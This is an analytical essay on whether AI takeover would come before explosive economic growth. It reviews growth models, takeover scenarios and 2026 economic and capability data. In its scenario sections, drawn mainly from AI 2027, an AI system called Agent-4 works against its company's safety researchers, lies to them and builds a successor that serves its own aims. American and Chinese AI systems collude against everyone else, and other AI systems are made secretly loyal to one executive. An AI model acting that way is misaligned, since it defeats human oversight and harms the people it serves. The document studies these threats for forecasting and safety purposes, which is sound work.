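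Their second reason is that AI workers may be cheap to add. They estimate that hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, a country that invested about 20 per cent of its output could reach explosive growth even without further technological progress. Many Western countries have invested that much. Their third reason is that automating many tasks within a few years would cause a large, though perhaps temporary, jump in output.

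Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine objections. They take regulation seriously, but think it would need lasting cooperation between governments to prevent explosive growth altogether. They find that many of the other objections lack numbers. For example, critics often say that a scarce input will limit growth, but don't calculate how much growth it would allow first. Even so, they think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not.

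They also find that explosive growth still happens if there is a delay of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them at work, with only a small reduction in the growth rate. This answers doubts that explosive growth will ever happen, but it does not help much in judging whether AI could take over or transform the world first, because the delay still postpones the acceleration by several years.

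Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, finds much slower growth. Sytsma compares two versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace them and, after a few years, help multiply their own numbers. Across 1,000 simulations, average growth was 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World (median 4.6 per cent), compared with 1.8 per cent without AI.

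Even in Agent World, growth is therefore usually well below Kokotajlo's 9 per cent mark over the twenty years as a whole. In most simulations, Agent World begins to pull away from Tool World within 10 to 15 years. The most important factors are how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support and how much the economy invests in that power. AI's share of research also matters. Where AI agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is only slightly higher than in Tool World, but where they make up at least 90 per cent, it is more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045.

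In those highly automated economies, productivity growth falls below its starting rate in the late 2030s, because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. It recovers only after 2042, when there are enough AI researchers to make up for this. People watching productivity in 2040 would see a slowdown, even though AI was already doing much of the research. Sytsma had to guess several of the most important inputs, so the dates are only illustrative. But in the simulations, growth can depend on the number of AI workers at least as much as on how capable each one is, and a takeover might need far fewer of them than faster growth would.

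### New products

Most growth models assume that someone who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that without this assumption, real GDP could grow only modestly even after machines have taken over all production. People could spend their new wealth on products that did not exist before, and output of those products might grow slowly.

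In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, and its output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 per cent a year. People already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When music makes up half of all spending, real GDP grows by 3 per cent, and when it makes up 90 per cent, by only 1.4 per cent. GDP growth has slowed even though everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music too.

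This resembles the bottleneck argument, but it holds even if machines can do every task. Trammell notes that anyone can already open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free. This adds almost nothing to growth, because readers now spend their money on new books. AI could likewise make one product after another almost free while spending moves on to the next. Output of new products might grow slowly because researchers would have to divide their time among more of them, or because producers would have little practice making them.

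Better statistics would not solve this problem. Surveys could estimate the value of free software or of new products when they first appear, but real GDP would still give the most weight to whatever people spend the most on. Statistical agencies could therefore do everything correctly and still report ordinary growth, so the argument goes further than the statistics reading of Kokotajlo's claim.

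Trammell does not think slow growth is certain. Machines that did everything a hundred times faster could also invent and produce the new products a hundred times faster, which he considers a powerful argument for explosive growth. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human company, will permanently limit growth before its rate rises more than tenfold. Overall, he sees about a one in two chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate of 3 per cent, which would keep it from passing the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth.

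If growth never reached that threshold, a takeover at any date would count as coming before explosive growth, even if AI had transformed everyday life decades earlier. That possibility is a serious problem for defining transformation by growth. It is a weaker reason to expect ordinary growth in the first few years of rapid automation, because people still want more housing, medical care and travel, and statisticians would record large increases in these before spending moved elsewhere.

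### Growth if nobody takes over

All of these models assume that property, markets and human control continue. In GATE, the planner keeps serving the typical household however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu count only output that agencies measure under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. Sytsma assumes that AI agents work reliably for human ends and that no catastrophe occurs, so his model leaves out the risk itself. He does calculate that the benefits of safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to justify choosing Tool World, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk.

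Davidson says his model can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but not when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or when it would kill everyone if its aims differed from ours. These abilities may well be correlated with economic ones, but the model does not estimate how closely.

The models therefore estimate when growth would accelerate if nobody took over first. They help estimate the growth capability and the growth lag in the earlier inequality, but not the takeover capability or the takeover lag. Suppose a model shows growth accelerating five years after AI becomes able to take over. The chance that growth comes first then depends on the yearly risk of a takeover, which even a perfect growth model could not provide. That chance is 59 per cent if the yearly risk is 10 per cent, and 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 2 per cent.

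## Scenario studies of takeover, seized power and gradual loss of control

Growth models leave out takeover. Researchers have studied it through scenarios, which follow one possible course of events in detail, and through studies of particular routes to power. These works differ on what state the economy would be in when people lost control, mostly because they assume different things about who uses advanced AI first and for what.

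### How large a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even if AI progress is gradual, one project might get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's picture of a transition like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project, or a single AI system, would become able to take over.

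Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

A project could build up a lead even if the rest of the world combined invents more. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader makes 12 innovations a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and everyone publishes half. After two years the leader can use 114 innovations and each rival 112. Its lead grows every year, although it made only 12 per cent of the innovations. But such a small lead matters only if having more innovations helps a project find new ones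 faster, which Kokotajlo expected to happen with AI.

Kokotajlo also doubted that rivals would catch up much faster than they do now, because people in the same kinds of companies and governments would still do the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He argued that the leader would not have to sell its inventions to survive, since investors or a government could cover its losses for years. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks far more leaks from a whole economy than from an AI project.

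One of his calculations overstates the leader's advantage. He supposes that the lead shrinks to six months and equates this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the industrial revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. It reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Christiano thinks a 12-month lead in such a world would be as hard to win as a lead of several decades was in the past, because rivals speed up too. If research runs 30 times faster for everyone, a rival does 30 years' worth of it in those 12 months.

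Kokotajlo later decided that his argument contained a big mistake and moved towards Christiano's position, because a lead measured in months shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is a year ahead, and research everywhere becomes ten times faster at the same moment. The rival now covers that year's worth of progress in about five weeks. The leader's technological advantage is unchanged, but it needs another nine years' worth of progress at the old pace to be a full year ahead again.

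He still thinks gradual progress can produce a decisive strategic advantage, but he accepts that this becomes less likely the more widely projects share the acceleration. This is close to the opposite of what he argued in 2019. The argument is much stronger if each project's speed depends on its own technology. The rival then enters the fast period a year late, by which time the leader has made ten years of progress.

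In the 2019 version, AI is already speeding up innovation around the world when the leader pulls away, so economic growth would probably have begun to rise. The scenario is therefore a better argument that a boom offers no protection than that people could lose control in a year of ordinary growth. To support the second claim, a scenario would need the speedup to stay confined to the leader.

### Research that speeds up behind closed doors

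A software intelligence explosion would be private in this sense. In such an explosion, AI systems improve the algorithms that AI runs on, and the improved systems do the next round of research better. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published several analyses of this in 2025. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish it from feedback loops that also run through chip design or chip manufacturing. The software loop could run in data centres that one company already has, whereas a loop that includes manufacturing needs a large part of the world's industry.

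Whether it would speed up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Call this number *r*. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they do, then:

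> time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes four months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 17 months with an *r* of 1.5, 40 months with an *r* of 1, and more than eight years with an *r* of 0.8. Eth and Davidson concluded from the history of AI software that *r* could well be above 1, but the data are rough, and small differences in *r* greatly change how long the improvement takes.

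In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They gave only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

This might barely show up in national accounts. A company with sales of $100 billion makes up about a thousandth of a $100 trillion world economy. If its research runs ten times faster for a year while its sales double, world growth rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Its sales might even fall, because chips running AI researchers cannot also serve customers.

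Ege Erdil and his co-authors doubt that research can advance so far ahead of the rest of the economy. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that researchers need such a wide range of skills that an AI system able to replace them completely could do many other jobs too. Firms would probably have automated much of the economy by then. AI research also needs computing power for experiments as well as training, and more computing power requires chip plants, power stations and the industries that supply them, all of which leave economic traces. Tamay Besiroglu, who has often written with Erdil, compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution an explosion of horsepower, because engines did get much more powerful but many other things had to change too.

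The main uncertainty is how far better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and nobody can shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster, far short of an unlimited explosion in research progress. But a company that sustained that speed for a year would gain four years of progress on rivals working at the old speed, so even a heavily constrained speedup could matter before economic growth accelerated.

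Erdil's argument about traces is stronger. Nobody can build enormous data centres without buying chips and electricity, and in the GATE model, too, investment rises long before output. These traces would show that a company had the capacity for a software explosion, but not whether it was using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design its next model, which is what matters here.

### A race inside one company

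*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario of this kind of private acceleration. A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents mainly to do AI research and keeps its best models in-house. The multiples below are ratios of its progress on algorithms to what its staff would achieve without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | In the economy |
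|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 times normal speed early in the year | OpenBrain earns $35 billion; the stock market rises 30% |
| January 2027 | 3 times | OpenBrain holds back its new model |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Customers still have only older models |
| September 2027 | 50 times | A cheap AI remote worker has been on sale since July |
| December 2027 | A superintelligent system advises officials | GDP "is ballooning" |
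| Mid-2028 | The system runs the company's computers | The public can use it, and GDP growth is "stratospheric" |

The turning point comes in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, the system now doing most of OpenBrain's research. The company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. The AI waits until 2030 before killing almost everyone.

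Growth comes more than two years before the takeover if we date the takeover by the killings, but the two are much closer together if we date it by the point of no return. Output is already rising in December 2027, but people would have had little time to learn this from official figures. The American government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends, so figures for the quarter in which the cheap remote worker appeared would come out in late October, around the time of the vote.

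The scenario could even count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. It gives no yearly growth rates for this period, but if world output grew by 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, 10 per cent in 2027 and 71 per cent in 2028, it would double over four years before it doubled in any single year. People would have lost control a year before that four-year doubling was complete.

In *AI 2027*, growth eventually rises by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, over a few years. If output normally doubles every 20 years, it would then double about every seven and a half months, growing by about 200 per cent a year. Most of this growth comes from robots and factories that the AI designs after securing its position.

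In the alternative "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Both endings have the same economic history until the vote, and both have a robot boom afterwards. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain expects to be making a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, whereas the race ending reaches that number by the end of that year. An observer therefore could not tell from fast growth which ending they were in.

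Growth lags because OpenBrain uses its chips for research and sells the public a weaker model. Kokotajlo has complained that real AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate them last. The public in the scenario doesn't know how far the research has gone. In its video summary, 80,000 Hours reminds viewers that they see everything, while people living through the same events would be largely unaware of what was happening.

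Whether takeover or faster growth comes first also depends on the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027* describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within a year, but considers it plausible that this could happen up to about five times slower or faster. If it took five years, the slow end of that range, firms would have much longer to use each generation of AI, and growth would probably accelerate well before the point of no return. If it took ten weeks, the fast end, growth might not accelerate at all before that point.

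*AI 2027* does allow for a shortage of computing power. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people, but research on algorithms goes only 50 times faster because experiments hold it back. A note explains that any speedup above about 25 times requires superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts would object here. If the speedup were capped at five times, OpenBrain would need ten months to make the progress it makes in one month of the scenario.

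The scenario also bears on the argument about leads, because OpenBrain's two-month lead over its Chinese rival in September amounts, at OpenBrain's speed, to more than eight years of ordinary progress on algorithms. The scenario fits less well with Kokotajlo's 2019 point about slow leaks, since Chinese spies copy an entire model in under two hours, and with it all the research that went into training it. In the end, no country's lead decides the outcome. The committee carries on partly because the lead is so small, and the American and Chinese AI systems later make a deal with each other at everyone else's expense.

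### Fast growth under an agreement

In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), mentioned earlier, the decisive moment comes before the boom instead of after it. The American and Chinese governments sign an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They prohibit AI companies from letting automated research accelerate out of control, require them to publish what they learn, and inspect each other's data centres.

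The economy then grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. Growth reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and the countries involved agree to limit themselves to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and most people live well on a state dividend paid to every citizen. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". By Christiano's test the scenario is clearly a slow takeoff, since at the average rate output would grow more than eightfold in four years without ever doubling in less than a year.

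In *AI 2040*, then, the economy grows at a rate far above the threshold for explosive growth while people remain in charge, and superintelligence comes years later. Growth comes first because governments restrain AI research but let firms spread existing AI through the economy, which is almost the reverse of what OpenBrain does. If the agreement broke down in 2035, the boom would have left the world with far more chips for a race, so the plan includes ways to destroy data centres built after the deal.

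Plan A is a recommendation, so it is even weaker evidence than *AI 2027* about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) expects it to be wrong in the same way as most science fiction, by making the future too easy for humans to understand. One reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement thought the political side needed more work, because a government frightened enough to make such a deal might simply take over the AI companies. A small group would then control the technology from the beginning.

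### People who use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if AI does exactly what a few people tell it to. In the past, anyone trying to seize a state has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader who can replace them with AI no longer has to persuade them. The study's main concerns are AI systems built to be loyal to one person, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to powerful abilities.

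The decisive step in a takeover could be an administrative decision about whose orders the AI follows. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how a company's chief executive could have obedient AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and notes that this would probably not be illegal. Economic output would not change that day, and there might be no visible effects for years, until the AI had spread through the government and the armed forces.

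Whether plotters could use AI to seize power before growth accelerates depends largely on how many people the AI has to replace. If they need it throughout the army and the civil service, they have to wait for slow public bodies to adopt it, and firms may be using it widely by then. Growth could well accelerate first in that case, although a government can order its own army to use AI and cannot order millions of firms and their customers to do so. If the plotters only need to plan and negotiate much better than everyone else, sole access to one system inside one company might be enough, and growth could still be 3 per cent when they take power.

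Kokotajlo expects control over AI to be very concentrated by default. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of a few models. The values of about ten artificial minds would then shape almost every important decision, and whoever chose those values would not need other people's help.

Something similar happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the AI obeys its instructions. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, ends up controlling it. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028 while robot factories multiply. Eventually the committee has to hand its power back to elected institutions or use the AI to end democracy. *AI 2027* says that either could happen, and that the members would probably have decided among themselves in 2028, even if outsiders still could not tell in 2030.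 Growth would have accelerated at about the same time as the decision, and would look much the same whichever way the members decided.

Wide access to AI would tend to raise growth and make it harder to seize power, because rivals, journalists and courts would have good AI too. If one group kept the best systems to itself, growth would tend to be slower and seizing power easier. A period of ordinary growth would therefore be more worrying if AI companies were making rapid progress that nobody outside them could use.

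### Losing control through the economy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about growth, because in their account people lose control through the ordinary workings of the economy, the state and culture. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because the systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence they never had to fight for. The systems also affect one another. Companies run by AI can lobby for rules in their favor, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

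Gradual loss of control would happen without anyone choosing it and without a single decisive moment. Each step looks sensible, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to firms that replace them. The most important assumption is that competition keeps pushing institutions to replace people, and that people fail to agree on a limit while they still have the influence to enforce it.

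Fast economic growth could hide the loss of power. Suppose wages fall from 60 per cent of national income to 25 per cent over ten years. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, total wages still rise by 8 per cent over the decade, so people feel slightly richer even though their share of income has more than halved. If the economy grows by only 3 per cent a year, the same fall in the wage share cuts total wages by 44 per cent, and voters would surely demand action.

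So growth would probably accelerate before or while people lost control in this way. The wage share and the shares of spending and public revenue that still depended on people would be better warning signs than total output.

Some parts of the process could come earlier. Officials might let AI draft laws, and voters might get most of their political information from it, while factories and hospitals ran much as before. If those changes alone made people lose control, they would lose it while growth was still ordinary, much as in the persuasion route in Kokotajlo's 2020 list.

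One objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do no paid work, but they own property and vote, and politicians seek their support. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, everyone might keep power in this way. But working people currently run the courts, tax offices and police forces that protect pensioners' claims, and no society has tried to keep those claims secure after machines have taken over that work too. *AI 2040* relies on such an arrangement, with a citizens' dividend and 8 per cent employment.

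### What detail can and cannot establish

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This work helps to show that the events in the scenario are consistent with each other. For instance, it helps to show that a company could afford the chips, or that a frightened committee might still vote to continue. Anyone who says that a loss of control could not come so soon after growth begins to rise now has to explain which step fails. This supports the weaker claim that events could happen in this order.

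The AI 2027 scenario does not make its order of events probable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance. But a low probability for one exact story is compatible with a high probability of takeover, because many other stories could end in the same way.

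The scenarios also don't provide independent support for Kokotajlo's earlier essays, because he led the team that wrote the scenarios. Some of the early predictions have done well. Astral Codex Ten credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. But *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and whether takeover comes before growth accelerates depends entirely on the later period.

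The probability that loss of control would come before growth accelerates depends on how likely each route is and how often loss of control would come first on that route. Suppose half the risk comes from private acceleration inside a company, where loss of control comes first four times out of five, and half from gradual disempowerment, where it comes first one time in five. The overall chance that it comes first is then 50 per cent. If the private route accounts for 70 per cent of the risk, the chance is 62 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about every scenario described here and still disagree about the order because they expect different routes.

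## What economic data show while AI capabilities rise

In several of these scenarios, AI improves enormously while the economy grows at its usual pace. Something similar has happened since early 2025, at least judging by AI's performance on the kinds of tasks researchers can measure.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the time horizons described earlier. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

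*IMF: global growth lowered to 3.1%* (Hou 2026, in Chinese) reports that world output grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025 and that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. Output would therefore rise by less than 7 per cent over 2025 and 2026 together.

American output rose by about 2.2 per cent over the four quarters to September 2026, though growth in the latest quarter looks stronger. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives an annual rate of 4.3 per cent for July to September. An annual rate shows what growth would be if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output rose by about 1 per cent in those three months. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the annual rate was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter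 of 2025. It was a little over 2 per cent in each of the next two quarters.

The capability trend is fairly solid, but the 27-hour figure is less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time.

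A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

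### What a booming industry adds to GDP

Even an industry that grows extremely fast has little effect on total growth while it is small. Its contribution is its share of the economy multiplied by its growth rate, so an industry that makes up 1 per cent of GDP and doubles in a year adds one percentage point. If the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent, total growth is about 3 per cent. The table continues the example for five years, with the industry doubling every year and prices staying constant.

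| Year | Industry's share at the start | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 14.7% |

After four years, the industry produces 16 times as much as it did at the start, but growth is still just below Kokotajlo's 9 per cent mark. The extra growth in the first year would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. BEA first estimated American growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 per cent, then raised the estimate to 4.3 per cent a month later. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 per cent, which BEA has since revised to 2.2 per cent.

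The industry's share does not have to rise. If its prices halve whenever its output doubles, customers keep spending the same amount, and the industry adds about one percentage point to annual economic growth for as long as this lasts.

GDP also leaves out much of what AI companies sell to other firms, because it counts only the value that each firm adds. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI and provides the same advice for the same fees. The value added by the AI company rises by at most $1 million, and the value added by the law firm falls by $1 million, so GDP does not rise. GDP rises only if the law firm does more work, or if the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

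Research inside AI companies is even harder to see in economic data. Statisticians count research as investment in national accounts, but they mostly value it at what it cost because firms rarely sell it. If a laboratory makes twice as much progress on the same budget, its recorded investment stays the same.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The comparison is rough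 because the multiples in *AI 2027* cover only progress on algorithms.

Outsiders have little chance to check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The researchers who saw it were also very uncertain how to interpret it. This gives some support to the scenarios of private acceleration, since a company's research could double in speed with no visible effect on GDP and only partial disclosure to the public. But a doubling is far short of the fiftyfold speedup that OpenBrain reaches before people lose control.

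### From written code to software people use

AI has advanced most in programming, so programming should be one of the first fields where greater capability raises output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They knew which AI tools each developer used and when, so they could match developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not, and compare how the two groups' work changed.

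Researchers measured coding activity by commits, or saved changes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

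Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. In an illustrative case, the two start out equally important in a standard production formula with this elasticity. If AI's contribution rises to 2.8 times its old level and people's stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If AI's contribution becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26 per cent. On these assumptions, even a much better coding tool would raise output little further unless it also took over some of the human steps.

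Releases are only a rough guide to output as measured by GDP. An app that nobody opens adds very little, but a change that prevents a bank's payment system from failing could be very valuable without appearing as a new product.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that firms were adopting AI quickly, but that most used it lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI.

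The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. This puts them on the falling part of the productivity J-curve. Most have not used AI on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. This is Furman's impression, not a survey result, but it shows how the average gain could be near zero even if a few firms have gained a lot.

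Feng (2026), in the Chinese-language report *Has AI really raised productivity?*, records these remarks from July 2026. It also records Furman's guess that AI had added about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.5, and rejects forecasts of 10 per cent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, accepts that AI has raised productivity in some areas, but denies that it explains the growth of American labour productivity in 2024 and 2025. By his calculation, output had fallen in 2026 relative to the labour and equipment used to produce it.

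### Construction that comes before productivity

An observer could also make the opposite mistake of treating a building boom as proof that AI has made the economy more productive. Suppose a country starts spending an extra 2 per cent of its GDP on data centres and makes all the equipment itself. GDP growth is two points higher that year, even if nobody ever uses the computers. If the country spends the same amount the next year, the spending adds nothing more to growth, and if the spending stops, growth falls by about two points.

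Firms in America now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. The simulation treats spending above its 2015–2022 trend as the effect of AI. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

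Furman found that the AI investment boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Firms' spending in the boom was equal to 1.3 per cent of GDP, but they imported roughly three-quarters of what they bought, so about one point of the 1.3 was production in other countries. Because the boom started more than two years ago, it has added only a little over a tenth of a point to growth per year. Rising share prices also make shareholders feel richer and spend more, and including this brings the total effect on GDP to 0.6 per cent.

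The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks have begun but are "debatable and not large". It also relies on a single model, which assumes that the central bank raises interest rates in response to the boom and that people base their expectations on past patterns in the data, not on what they think AI will be able to do.

Imports reduce the effect of the extra spending on American GDP but not on world GDP. If the United States produces about a quarter of world output, its extra spending adds about 0.3 per cent to world output, provided that factories did not make fewer other things as a result. Some of the gain goes to countries that make the equipment. The IMF expects South Korea to grow by 3.3 per cent in 2026, partly because of strong foreign demand for its computer chips.

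Other American investment has shrunk at the same time. Excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment, private investment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. After allowing for construction costs, spending on new factories fell by 22 per cent over the past year, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell by 13 per cent. The GATE model predicted this kind of shift towards computing. AI may not be the only cause, since interest rates have risen for other reasons too.

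A quarter of 4.3 per cent growth is weak evidence of how capable AI is. BEA revised the figure upwards mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than it had estimated. Both could fall quickly if investors lost confidence, even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

### Christiano's investment forecast

In the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He guessed that spending, including the cost of new computing centres, would reach "trillions" before AI transformed the world. He also guessed that rising share prices would pay for much of it and that AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too. He gave no date, so data from 2026 can only show whether spending and revenues are heading toward those levels.

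AI's effect is clear in investment data. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had combined capital spending of more than $400 billion in 2025, up from roughly $97 billion five years earlier, and puts their projected spending for 2026 at more than $800 billion. It projects total spending on the American data-centre boom of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. That would be 3.6 per cent of GDP, a larger share than in the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

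These figures measure something slightly different from what Christiano was estimating. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment but not researchers' pay, and the companies use many of their computers to serve customers. The total is close to the first trillion if we count all the data centres, as Christiano did, but probably well below $800 billion if we count only research.

Revenues are much further behind. According to Carollo and colleagues, companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. That industry's size was nearly $500 billion when Shulman listed it in 2021, so even a large part of it would be hundreds of billions at most. The five technology companies' capital spending in 2026 is set to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly depend on loans, leases and outside investors.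 Christiano said, though, that most of the investment would be made in the hope of future profits, and so far it has been.

This is evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said his model "pretty darn prohibited" the combination of trillions in investment and trillions in revenue, and one of the two is now close to that level. The money has also arrived over several years rather than in the single sudden jump that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

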